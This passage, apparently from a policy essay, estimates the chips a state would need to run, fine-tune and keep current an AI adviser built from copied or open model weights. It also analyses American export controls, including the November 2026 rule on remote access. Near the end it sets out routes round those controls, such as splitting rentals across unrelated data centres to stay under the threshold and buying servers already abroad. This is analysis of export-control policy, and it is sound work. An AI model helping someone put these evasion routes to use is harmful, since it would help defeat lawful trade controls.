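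More chips also don't let a state look much further ahead. Suppose a crisis has 20 turns, with five serious options at each, and the model writes 2,000 tokens to consider each option. Exploring every path would take about 2.4 × 10^17 tokens. A million agents writing 100 tokens a second each would need 75 years. Ten times as many chips would let them explore only one or two more turns in the same time, because each extra turn multiplies the work by five. A practical search has to discard most paths early, as AlphaGo Zero did, so it again depends on how well the model judges a position.

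### How many agents a state can run

A leadership might want to run very large teams of agents even if the benefits are doubtful, so it's useful to know how many agents its chips could support. If each agent writes 100 tokens a second without pausing, then at Epoch AI's estimated speeds for Kimi K2.6, one chip can support about 56 agents with short inputs (8,000 tokens) but only 1.4 with long ones (128,000 tokens).

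A team of 950 agents, the number used in the DNA search, would therefore need about a quarter of a rack with short inputs and about nine racks with long ones. A million agents would need about 18,000 GPUs with short inputs and about 700,000 with long ones. The table shows how many agents a given number of chips can support.

| Chips of the GB200 type | Comparable to | Agents, short inputs | Agents, long inputs |
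|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | One server for a private office | 440 | 12 |
| 64 | The same office with spares, two networks and two sites | 3,600 | 90 |
| 1,000 | A large leadership's adviser | 56,000 | 1,400 |
| 72,000 | A tenth of the AI computing power inside China | 4 million | 100,000 |
| 720,000 | All the AI computing power inside China | 40 million | 1 million |

The last two rows are based on ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million H100-equivalents, converted at 2.5 per chip. They overstate China's capacity, because most of its chips are older types that run large models poorly.

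China's chip supply would therefore start to limit the number of agents at between a hundred thousand and a few million. A million agents with short inputs would take about 45,000 H100-equivalents, almost a fifth of the computing power that ChinaTalk estimates is running inference in China at any moment. The government could take that much, but companies would have to turn customers away. With long inputs, the same million agents would need nearly every AI chip in the country.

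The long-input figure is more realistic for agents, although it ignores caching. Even with caching, SemiAnalysis' measurements of the larger Kimi K3 imply only 92 output tokens a second per GPU. That is slightly less than one agent writes, so a million agents running K3 would need about 1.1 million GPUs. Epoch AI's figures also assume only 35 tokens a second for each user, and in SemiAnalysis' B300 tests, raising each user's speed to 100 tokens a second roughly halved K3's total output.

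But agents rarely write without pausing. About 20,000 GPUs could run a million K2.6 sessions, even with long inputs, if the sessions used tokens as slowly as those in the DNA search.

A sanctioned state with 64 chips reaches the limit of its computing power much sooner. It can run about 90 agents continuously with long inputs. That is still enough for an effort the size of the DNA search, and possibly for one like the HAWK attack if the work is spread over a few weeks instead of 60 hours. Having few chips slows such a state down, which matters a great deal in a crisis but much less when it is preparing for a trade negotiation next year.

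### What extra inference does to the value of stolen weights

Ord argues that inference scaling makes stolen weights less valuable. Suppose training levels off at about the capability of GPT-5, while the inference spent on each task grows a hundredfold. Someone who steals the weights avoids the cost of training but still has to pay for the inference. At the scale on which companies serve the public, inference would make up most of the total cost, so the theft would save relatively little.

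Using more inference per task also reduces the number of copies of a stolen model that a thief can run. If each task needs a hundred times as much inference, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies this to states and suggests that the state with the most chips and power for inference could outcompete one that steals a frontier model.

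The October 2025 version of Ord's argument is more cautious than the February one. He writes that inference scaling would "somewhat" reduce the value of securing weights, but that a thief who wants high performance on a small number of tasks may gain, because more models can reach the necessary level when their user can spend heavily on each task. Ord's example is someone seeking information about chemical or biological weapons, but the exception also fits a leadership adviser, because a cabinet faces a limited number of questions that deserve a billion tokens each. The middle case's 90 chips could handle roughly 20 such questions a month in their idle hours if the inputs are long, or roughly 90 if they are medium.

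A state with more chips would still have an advantage on each question. The February essay gives a rule of thumb that using ten times as much compute for inference improves answers about as much as using five times as much for pre-training. By that rule, a rival that could use only a hundredth as much compute on a question would get answers like those of a model with a twenty-fifth of the pre-training. That would be a serious handicap, but the rule applies only until the gains level off. For strategic advice they probably level off early, because selectors are poor at picking the best answer. A hundredfold advantage in chips should help much more in codebreaking or the search for flaws in an enemy's software, where a program can test each attempt.

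Ord also expects export controls to become less effective at limiting the spread of AI. Training a frontier model usually requires one enormous data centre, whereas inference can run in many smaller ones. A state could use smuggled servers in ten different buildings almost as well as in one, because most agents can work separately. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argues that American chip controls, like many other AI rules, rest on the assumption that capability comes mainly from ever larger training runs. If more of it comes from reasoning at the time of use, a control designed to prevent those runs will be less effective. It will still have some effect, since a country short of chips for training is also short of chips to run a million agents.

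Ord's scenario depends on training levelling off, so that a stolen copy stays close to the best available model. The cryptography results suggest that newer weights still matter a great deal. Anthropic reports that within a year language models went from failing to break even the most basic ciphers to finding flaws that experts had missed. A rival with year-old weights would probably not have found the HAWK attack, however many copies it ran.

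## Adapting the weights and keeping the adviser current

A copied model contains no information about events after its training and little about the government it is supposed to advise. A state can fix this in four ways, and the most demanding can take thousands of times as much computing power as the least. It can supply new documents with each question, which involves no training. It can train a small set of add-on weights and leave the original weights unchanged. It can retrain all the weights on new examples, which is called full fine-tuning. Or it can use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kind of attempt more likely.

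### New facts through documents

Most of what an adviser must learn is news, such as who won an election or what an ambassador cabled last night. Staff can supply it as text. Kimi K3 accepts about a million tokens at once, or nearly 800,000 words, and a search program can find the relevant documents in a larger archive.

Giving the model documents to read takes ordinary inference, which the chip counts for the adviser already include. Moonshot charges outside customers 3 dollars per million tokens of new input and 30 cents per million tokens of cached input, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*. A 128,000-token dossier therefore costs 38 cents to read the first time and 4 cents after that. A government can make the same saving on its own machines. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a system that stores the model's intermediate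 results on disk, so it doesn't have to process the same opening text twice. A foreign ministry could process its treaties and biographies once and start every request with them.

Documents can also teach a model a method, up to a point. In *SLAI T-Rex*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash on turning written business problems into programs that find the best plan. It failed 661 times with no examples in the prompt and 425 times with five. Formatting and programming errors fell from 199 to 59, but errors of understanding were more persistent. In one staffing problem, the model still allowed fractions of a worker when given examples.

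### Fine-tuning

The computing needed for training is roughly

operations = 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

Of the six operations per active parameter per token, two process the text, as in inference, and four compute how to change the weights. A billion tokens is already a large archive, around 1.5 million pages. Training K3, which has 104 billion active parameters, on that many tokens takes 6.2 × 10^20 operations. An H100 running at 40% of its rated speed needs about 440 hours for that, and about 44,000 hours for 100 billion tokens.

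Memory is a bigger obstacle than time. Standard training keeps about 16 bytes for every weight: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient (the direction in which to change it), and 12 for a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages. For K3's 2.8 trillion weights, that comes to 45 terabytes, which would fill 560 H100s or about 160 B300s before loading any text. Running the model takes only eight B300s. But a state that has 560 H100s can train on a billion tokens in under an hour and 100 billion in a little over three days.

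Engineers can use fewer chips by keeping the last 12 bytes in the servers' ordinary memory and moving them to the chips in pieces, as Li and colleagues did. The remaining 11 terabytes would barely fit on about 40 B300s. A sanctioned state with 64 B300s could just about retrain K3 this way if it took the adviser offline and had a fast enough network between its servers.

Most governments wouldn't need to. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves each large table of weights W as it is and adds the product of two thin tables, B and A:

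W′ = W + γBA, where γ is a fixed scaling factor.

A table of 7,168 by 7,168 has 51 million weights. If B and A are each 32 numbers wide, they have only 459,000 in total, less than 1% as many. The training software needs gradients and running averages only for those. According to *LoRA Without Regret*, by the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, full fine-tuning usually takes about ten times as many chips as running the model, whereas LoRA takes only slightly more than running it. LoRA also takes less computing than full fine-tuning, because the software never calculates changes to the original weights. Hugging Face's guide to reproducing the company's results, also called *LoRA Without Regret*, puts LoRA's computing at about 67% of full fine-tuning's. Training on a billion tokens would then take about 290 H100-hours, or one night on two B300 servers.

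In Thinking Machines Lab's experiments, LoRA learned as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, but less efficiently when a dataset held more than the add-on weights could store. LoRA is therefore suitable for teaching a model a ministry's terminology or briefing format, but less suitable for teaching it a whole archive. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found that the two methods leave very different structures in the weights, so two models that do equally well on the training task might still behave differently on others.

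The technique is easy to learn. Thinking Machines Lab's Tinker lets any customer fine-tune Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model. A government wouldn't send its secrets to such a service, but its engineers could practise there on harmless data.

A few thousand documents can change a model of this size, sometimes in ways its trainers don't want. In a side experiment for *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers fine-tuned Kimi K2.6 on short stories that gave different marker traits to different groups of human helpers. After three passes through 2,800 stories, the model showed the trait of the helpers from elite universities 65% of the time and the other trait 23%. With a larger set of stories and a learning rate five times as high, the figures were 27% and 23%, and the difference was no longer clear. A cabinet office that fine-tunes its adviser on old memos could likewise pass on their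 writers' habits without noticing.

### Reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning needs examples of good answers, while reinforcement learning needs only a way to score answers, so reinforcement learning can teach a model to do things that nobody has written down. But the model has to generate each attempt before it can learn from it, which adds at least two operations per parameter per token to the six that training takes. Generating text also uses chips less efficiently than training does.

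It also yields very little information per token. In ordinary fine-tuning, every token of a good answer tells the model something. In reinforcement learning, thousands of tokens may earn a single score. Thinking Machines Lab estimates that the model absorbs about a thousand times less information per token. (For the same reason, LoRA matched full training in its reinforcement-learning tests even with the thinnest possible add-on, so memory need not be an obstacle.)

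In a typical training step in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), the model attempted each of 48 mathematics problems 16 times, with up to about 14,000 tokens per attempt. One small change to the weights therefore took as many as 11 million tokens. For K3, a thousand such steps would take at least 6,400 H100-hours, and probably several times that.

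Published totals vary enormously:

| Work | Model | Computing |
|---|---|---|
| *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data* (2026) | Three models, the smallest with 8 billion parameters | About 210 GPU-hours for all training runs |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero, as Khatri and colleagues report it | 671 billion parameters, 37 billion active | 100,000 H800-hours, or 3.75% of its pre-training |
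| Khatri and colleagues' longest run | 8 billion parameters | 100,000 GB200-hours |

The project that needed the least computing power used factual answers of at most 512 tokens and trained only add-on weights. It found that training on harmless facts makes models leak more of the private data they have memorised, which should worry any office that trains an adviser on secret files.

The longest run would take about four days on a thousand GB200s, or 17 months on eight. K3 has 13 times as many active parameters as the model in that run, so training it the same way would take nearly two months on a thousand chips. A stock of chips sized for running an adviser begins to look small for training on this scale.

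The results are also hard to predict. Khatri and colleagues found that the share of problems a model solves follows an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the score at the start, A is the ceiling, C is the amount of computing used, C_mid is the amount that brings half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the score rises. If B is 1, using three times C_mid brings 75% of the gain and nine times brings 90%. The ceiling depends on the training recipe. For example, using more precise numbers in the model's final layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Some methods that looked best in small runs did worse in large ones. Engineers can predict the results of a stable recipe once they have found it, but the search also takes computing.

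These were mathematics problems with known answers. Most strategic advice is harder to check. For tasks that are hard to check, DeepSeek has its model grade attempts itself against written criteria, with a small set of human judgements as a guide. A government could do the same with criteria from its diplomats. The adviser would probably get better at meeting the criteria, but if the grader misjudges a foreign leader, the adviser will learn the same mistake in training.

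### Training on Huawei's chips

Chinese companies have had more trouble moving training off Nvidia hardware than moving inference. But Li and colleagues at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute retrained all the weights of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 1.6-trillion-parameter model, on Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. They used at least 1,000 chips, according to the Shenzhen government figure cited in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*.

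With publicly available settings, the chips did useful calculation at only 11.67% of their rated speed. Communication between chips took more than half the time, and the model's unusual attention design left the fastest circuits idle while data moved. The team divided the model differently, merged thousands of tiny operations into larger ones, and built an AI agent that rewrote the slowest routines. This raised utilisation to 34.22%, not far below the 40% assumed here for an H100.

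If K3 reached the same utilisation, and a 910C counts as three quarters of an H100, a billion tokens would take about 690 chip-hours. A thousand chips would finish in about 40 minutes, or two hours without the improvements. Adapting an adviser is a small enough job that even the slower run is good enough.

The team developed its training method on the smaller V4-Flash. It first trained the model on a mixture of texts, mostly about planning and optimisation, and then fine-tuned it on about 10,000 worked problems using a cluster of 128 chips. The fine-tuning took 220 steps of 128 examples, each up to 8,192 tokens long, or at most 231 million tokens in total. By the formula, the same fine-tuning of K3 would take about 100 H100-hours. V4-Flash's average score on four tests rose from 60.5% to 71.8%, compared with 67.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Mini. The full method raised V4-Pro's score from 70.2%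 to 77.3% when the model had four tries at each problem.

Training on 50,000 uncleaned examples instead of 10,000 lowered the score on one test from 62.7% to 58.7%, probably because the model had generated the examples itself and some were wrong. The team got better results by having one AI system repair the 10,000 examples, having a second review the repairs, and then running the programs. About 1,100 examples failed these checks. A ministry can't run a program to find out whether a memo gave good advice, so it would have to pay experienced people to check.

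When the team left general text out of the first stage of training, scores on general tests dropped by 10 to 15 points, with no gain on the planning problems. An adviser trained only on diplomatic cables could get worse at arithmetic and law without improving at diplomacy.

This work covers only fine-tuning and continued training, and the team left reinforcement learning for later. Chinese chips may still be able to do the rest. BestHub's *Beyond DeepSeek V4* describes a trillion-parameter model that a Chinese team trained from start to finish on domestic chips in a 30-day cycle. If that account is right, the chips work, and the remaining constraint is how many are available.

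### How quickly a copy ages

A copied model still falls behind its source. New documents keep its facts current and fine-tuning adapts it to its users, but the developer goes on to train a model that reasons better, which the rival can't get without stealing again.

To measure the gap, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines the results of 179 models on 38 tests into one scale, on which GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year, so a year-old copy trails the newest model by about the difference between those two. The paper also relates the scale to the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long a person would need. A gain of 0.55 units multiplies that length by 7.6, so if the newest model can handle a task that takes an analyst a week, the year-old copy can handle one that takes most of a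 day.

This trend runs only to late 2025. The rate also rose from 0.35 units a year before April 2024 to 0.69 afterwards, so a copy stolen now may fall behind faster than the average rate. The tests lean towards mathematics and reasoning, so they are a poor guide to how much worse an outdated copy's advice on a treaty would be.

A rival can replace its copy with a newer model, however. When Moonshot published K3's weights in July 2026, a state running the smaller K2.6 could switch to K3 without stealing anything, as long as its chips had enough memory. Free replacements limit how far behind an adviser can fall. They also limit the value of theft. If open-weight models trail the best closed ones by eight months, a newly stolen model loses its advantage over the free ones in about eight months. A state that relies on free models, though, needs companies to keep releasing them.

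### Building a successor

To keep up without stealing or waiting, a rival has to train its own models. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro, which has 49 billion active parameters, on 33 trillion tokens. By the formula, that took 9.7 × 10^24 operations, or about 3,200 H100s running for 90 days. A run of 10^26 operations would take about ten times as many H100s over the same period. Even the smaller run needs more computing power than an adviser's thousand chips provide, since those are equivalent to 2,500 H100s.

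Besides doing the final training run, developers have to find out which designs, data and settings are worth using, mostly by training smaller models. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GB200-hours, or about a million H100-hours, to compare recipes for just one stage of training. A lab that can't run such comparisons has to copy other people's published recipes or guess.

A developer also needs data, and can have an existing model write textbooks, solutions and practice tasks for the next one. At about 1,700 tokens a second per chip, a thousand GB200s running K3 would take a week to write a trillion tokens, and eight would take more than two years. If the developer keeps only one text in five, the work takes five times as long.

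After the main training, DeepSeek trained more than ten specialist models, each with its own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and then merged their abilities into one model. In this last stage, the combined model writes an answer and learns to match the probabilities that a specialist gives to every possible next token. DeepSeek found that using all the probabilities makes training more stable. Somebody who distils a model through its public service usually sees only the text it writes, but a thief who has copied the weights can read all the probabilities, which makes the stolen model a better teacher. The student would get close to its teacher fairly cheaply, but the thief would still need better data, methods or scale to overtake it.

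Suppose the final run takes a fifth of all the computing that goes into a new model. Developing a V4-Pro would then occupy about 3,900 H100s for a year, and developing a model with a 10^26-operation final run would occupy about 40,000. China has enough chips for several such projects, but its labs compete with one another for those chips and also need them to serve customers. American labs can put more computing into every stage. Chip scarcity hurts a rival most in developing new models, because a research lab can always use more chips to run more experiments, whereas an adviser with 200 users gains little from chips beyond the first thousand or so.

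### Less computing for the same ability

The main counterweight is that developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. Ho and colleagues estimate that the computing needed to reach a given score falls about sixfold a year. They assume that capability equals k × log(computing) + b, where b rises as methods improve. With k at 0.168 and b rising by 0.297 a year, the computing needed falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six. A model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two.

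The estimate is very uncertain. The value of k comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, and the range for the yearly saving runs from nothing to fiftyfold. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an earlier estimate of threefold, plus a 1.3-fold yearly improvement in the computing a dollar buys. Chinese labs contribute to the gains too. Moonshot said K3's training was about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor's, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*.

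These figures can be used to convert a shortage of chips into a delay. Suppose a rival has a tenth of the leaders' computing power for training and never gets any more. If the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls sixfold a year, the rival can match today's best model in about 15 months. It would need just over two years if the yearly fall were threefold, and about seven months if it were fiftyfold.

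The leaders will have made further progress by then. If export controls stop this rival's stock of computing from growing, better methods alone add about 0.3 units a year, compared with 0.55 at the frontier, so it falls behind by another five or six months of progress every year. If the controls instead let its computing grow as fast as the leaders' but keep it at a tenth of theirs, the rival stays about 0.39 units, or eight months, behind.

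Both calculations assume that the rival learns of each new method as soon as the leaders do. This is roughly true of published methods but much less true of those that companies keep secret. A rival with few chips may also find fewer methods of its own. According to the treaty study, AI may automate much of this research relatively early, in which case a country with more chips could run more artificial researchers and improve its methods faster.

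### When an older adviser is good enough

Much of a leadership's work only has to meet a fixed standard. A model that can summarise a cable accurately, or find the clause in a draft treaty that contradicts an earlier one, stays just as good at it when somebody else trains a better model. For a government that had no such help before, a two-year-old model could be a large improvement.

Having an older adviser matters when the other side is using a better one against you. Suppose two states are bargaining over the price of gas. The seller would accept anything above 60, and the buyer would pay up to 100. The buyer's adviser studies the seller's budget and storage and estimates that the seller's minimum is between 55 and 65. The seller's older adviser can only narrow the buyer's maximum to between 70 and 130. The buyer can offer 66 and refuse to go higher, while the seller can't tell whether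 refusing would bring 90 or lose the sale. The older adviser may be better than any staff the seller ever had, but the seller could still get a worse price than when neither side had an AI adviser.

We don't know how often a newer model would give a state such an advantage. In this example, the buyer's data on storage may matter more than its model, and a seller with another customer willing to pay 85 can walk away. A better adviser might also find a deal that suits both sides, such as a longer contract at a steadier price. I expect a six-month lag to make little difference in most negotiations, and a lag of several years to matter a good deal.

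A rival can also make up for some ageing with extra inference. Ord gives a rule of thumb that ten times as much computing per question is worth about five times as much pre-training. On Ho and colleagues' scale, that is about 0.27 units, or half a year of progress. Serving the 200 users in the middle case would then take 900 chips instead of 90. Offsetting a full year would take 9,000, so a rival can't repeat this for long, even before the gains level off.

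## What the export rules cover, and whether a small system falls under them

An exporter needs an American licence to send even one leading AI chip to China. Until November 2026, a company that rented out the same chips from a data centre in Malaysia usually needed no licence. It now needs one only above a certain volume. So whether a small adviser falls under the rules depends less on its size than on how the state gets the chips.

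### What the rules measure

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the controls. Its main measure of a chip is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operation.

An H100 carries out about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. If a chip handles several number formats, its TPP is the highest result among them. Under the rules of October 2023, a data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needs a licence for export to China.

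A designer could get round that limit by selling several smaller chips that work together, so BIS also measures performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 needs a licence if its density is 5.92 or more. Further limits cover chips in between, starting at a TPP of 2,400 for those with low density. Nvidia designed the H20 to fall just below that 2,400 limit, with a TPP of about 2,370.

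All these limits apply to each chip, so splitting an order into small batches doesn't avoid them. They also apply to chips that a Taiwanese factory makes for Nvidia, because the United States claims jurisdiction over foreign-made chips that depend on American technology.

TPP doesn't measure memory speed, so the H20 could have a low TPP and still be good at inference. In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment to the control list (Covington, *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing*, 2024). According to BIS, the October 2023 rules were meant to restrict China's ability both to buy advanced chips and to make them, and the equipment controls serve the second purpose.

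### Changes since 2022

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | First controls on AI chips and chipmaking tools for China, based partly on how fast chips exchange data |
| October 2023 | Performance density replaces data-exchange speed, and the rules cover more tools |
| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory and more tools |
| January 2025 | Stricter checks by chip factories on their customers; the AI Diffusion Rule extends licensing to most of the world and to some model weights |
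| April 2025 | The government requires a licence for the H20 |
| May 2025 | BIS announces that it won't enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
| July to August 2025 | The government reverses its decision on the H20 and starts granting licences |
| January 2026 | BIS agrees to consider H200 sales to China case by case |
| 16 November 2026 | BIS issues a rule on chips that Chinese companies rent abroad |

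The H20 had been legal to sell until April 2025, so licensing it again restored part of an earlier trade. The H200, by contrast, has a TPP more than three times the 2023 limit and had faced a presumption of denial, meaning that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would normally refuse a licence. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for the H200 and its equivalents, provided they were already on sale in the United States. It also capped total memory bandwidth, which excluded the B200 and B300.

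Renting computing power mostly escaped control during these years. BIS concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that its rules did not cover supplying computing power over a network, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company could therefore use chips in Malaysia that nobody could legally ship to it in Shanghai. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, August 2026) reported that an American agency was mapping these arrangements after the release of Kimi K3 drew attention to them.

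### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) sets out two new licence requirements, one for data centres with Chinese customers and one for shipments to five countries. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026.

The requirement for data centres covers any overseas facility that supplies "significant volumes" of computing to companies based in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the American list of countries under an arms embargo. China is on that list. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as more than 12 million aggregate TPP, the sum of the ratings of all the chips involved. That is about 760 H100s. It is only about 200 B300s, because a B300 can carry out up to 15,000 trillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 60,000.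 (A B300 therefore counts as nearly four H100s under the rule, rather than the 2.5 in the usual count of H100-equivalents.)

An exporter needs the licence if it knows the chips will go to such a data centre. In American export law, knowing includes being aware of a high probability that they will, so an exporter can't protect itself by asking no questions. The rule requires data centres to check who owns or controls their customers, directly or indirectly. BIS adds up the computing power of data centres that share resources and balance work between them, so dividing the work among connected sites doesn't avoid the threshold.

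This rule can also apply to chips that are already abroad, unlike an ordinary rule on shipments. If a data centre starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold, it needs a licence even if it bought the chips years ago for other customers. Data centres already doing so when the rule appeared must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". BIS will decide applications case by case.

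The second requirement covers shipments of advanced chips, of any size, to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk that buyers will pass chips on. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries to the list. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these as monthly reports.

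The data-centre requirement exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers or posts for social media users. BIS judged that these don't pose the same threat to national security. So ByteDance could rent chips to recommend videos but might need a licence to train a chatbot on the same kind of chips.

Companies went further than the rule required. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) cites a Korean report that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. A ministry in Kuala Lumpur that wanted one server for its own AI adviser could be unable to get it, even though its order has nothing to do with China.

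According to the same article, Chinese companies can still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. The rule covers exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, but not sales to data centres in the United States. This gap could help a Chinese company train models, but China's leaders would be very unlikely to keep their secrets on a server in the United States.

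### Applying the rules to an adviser

Of these limits, only the data-centre threshold depends on the number of chips. The table compares it with advisers that run K3 on B300s, which have 60,000 TPP each. For the middle case with long inputs, the table uses the lower estimate, which accounts for K3's design.

| Adviser | B300s | Aggregate TPP | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| One server | 8 | 480,000 | 4% |
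| Small case with spares, two networks and two sites | 64 | 3.8 million | 32% |
| Middle case, 25,000-token inputs | 90 | 5.4 million | 45% |
| Middle case, 128,000-token inputs | 370 | 22 million | 185% |
| Large case, 25,000-token inputs | 900 | 54 million | 450% |

Suppose a Chinese internet company bought a server with eight H20s in 2024, when no licence was necessary. The later restrictions on new sales don't require it to return the server. Together the chips have 768 gigabytes of memory, enough for Kimi K2.6 but not for K3. If the company gives the server to the cabinet office, the transfer might require an American licence, depending on the new user and purpose. To enforce that, American officials would have to learn that the server had moved between two buildings in Beijing. The data-centre threshold doesn't apply, since nobody is renting out computing abroad.

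The licence requirement for the five countries applies to new shipments, so a Brazilian ministry can keep using the servers it already has. A country such as Chile, which is neither one of the five nor in the restricted country groups, can still buy new servers for its own use without a licence.

Exporting even one B300 to China requires a licence, so smuggling in a single server with eight of them breaks the rules. To stop it, officials would have to notice a false customer or destination on one order, or find the crate in transit. The November rule gives them another chance, because shipping the server to a front company in Malaysia now also requires a licence unless the recipient has an American parent company. A smuggler can respond by using a country the rule doesn't cover or by buying a server that is already in Malaysia.

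Trade statistics won't reveal such a small purchase. Nanos and colleagues infer large-scale smuggling partly from the fact that China records server imports from Taiwan worth 75 times what Taiwan records shipping to China. Some of the gap has legitimate causes, because China records where goods were made while Taiwan records where it sends them, and the figures include ordinary servers. From these data they estimate that the smuggling involved at least 11 billion dollars' worth of servers in 2026. One Blackwell server at the Chinese dealers' price of about 3 million dollars would be less than 0.03% of that.

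A rack of 72 GB300s has an aggregate TPP of about 4.3 million, roughly a third of the threshold for the data-centre licence requirement. A data centre in Japan could rent the rack to a Chinese government office without needing a licence under that requirement, provided it had no other Chinese customers. Shipping a rack to a data centre in Malaysia might have required a licence, depending on when it arrived and who owns the data centre.

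The rule is less clear if the data centre has other Chinese customers. Morrison Foerster describe the threshold as applying to computing supplied to "companies" from the listed countries, which suggests that BIS would add up the computing supplied to all of them. The Wiley summary refers to "an entity", and the rule's own text uses both forms. In a building that already serves ByteDance on a large scale, even an eight-chip adviser would need to be covered by a licence if BIS combines customers, but it would be far below the threshold if BIS counts each one separately.

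An adviser running on 900 chips at one site would be well above the threshold. The state could instead rent 180 chips from each of five unrelated companies and load a copy of the model at each. Most agents can work separately, so this would reduce performance only slightly, and the five sites would not count as linked data centres if they shared no work or data. Officials would have to discover that five small customers, probably with different names and owners on paper, were working for the same government. But renting would give five companies a chance to spy on the adviser, so the state would probably prefer to own its chips.

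If Huawei sells 16 Ascend chips to the Chinese government, the chips cross no border, so American officials have no shipment to inspect and no volume threshold to apply. The controls instead limit the tools, memory and foreign factories that Huawei can use to make the chips. The January 2025 rule on factories, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), added procedures for chipmakers and packaging companies to check what they are making and for whom. The November rule narrows the ways they can show that a design isn't a restricted AI chip.

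These measures can reduce the number of chips Huawei makes, but they can't determine who gets the first 16. The memory control may not affect the Ascend 950PR, the type of chip a small office would use, since Epoch AI thinks it uses slower memory instead of HBM. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world could violate American rules, because Huawei had probably made them with American technology. That warning could deter a bank in Jakarta with business in New York, but it is unlikely to deter the Chinese government.

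### The supercomputer controls of the 1990s

The United States faced a similar problem with supercomputers during the Cold War, when it and its allies restricted sales of fast computers to communist countries but ordinary machines kept exceeding the limits. The Commerce and Defense Departments later commissioned a study of where to set a new limit. Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart of Stanford University published it in 1995 as *Building on the Basics*.

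They argued that the controls made sense only under three conditions. There had to be important military problems that required high-performance computers, rival countries had to have the expertise to work on those problems, and the computers had to have features that made them possible to control. The study turned this into a test for any proposed threshold T. Let A be the speed of the best computer that a rival can get whatever the exporter does, and U the speed that an important use requires. The control can prevent that use only if

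A < T ≤ U.

If the export threshold is below the speed of the fastest machine the rival can get anyway, exporters lose sales without keeping those machines from the rival. If the threshold is above the minimum speed the use requires, the rival can legally buy a machine that is fast enough. If that minimum is below the speed the rival can get anyway, no threshold can prevent the use.

The study measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). It estimated that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already too widespread to control in 1995, rising to about 7,000 by 1997. Some important military applications needed around 7,000 MTOPS and others needed 10,000 or more, so a threshold set above the uncontrollable speeds could still cover computers that some of these applications needed.

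Many older military uses needed far less computing power than that range. The clearest example is the design of early nuclear weapons. The scientists who designed the bombs of 1945 used desk calculators and punched-card machines. A country that wanted such a weapon in the 1990s needed fissile material and engineering skill, but an office computer was fast enough for much of the calculation. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart didn't dismiss these uses as unimportant, but argued that controls on supercomputers couldn't stop them.

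The government raised its limits soon afterwards. From January 1996, American companies needed no licence to sell computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS to civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia, or up to 2,000 MTOPS to military buyers. By early 2001 the limit for these countries was 85,000 MTOPS, and in 2002 it rose to 190,000, 27 times the civilian limit of 1996. Processors had become faster, and buyers could link small machines to do the work of a large one. With each increase, the government stopped trying to prevent uses that needed less than the new limit.

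For the adviser, U corresponds to N, the number of chips it needs, and A corresponds to R, the number the state can get and spare despite the controls. For China, N is at most about 5,000 H100-equivalents, a small share of the roughly 120,000 that Huawei should produce in 2026 with Chinese-made HBM alone. By the Stanford test, China's adviser is in the same category as early weapon design, because it may be very important but needs too little computing for a threshold to prevent it.

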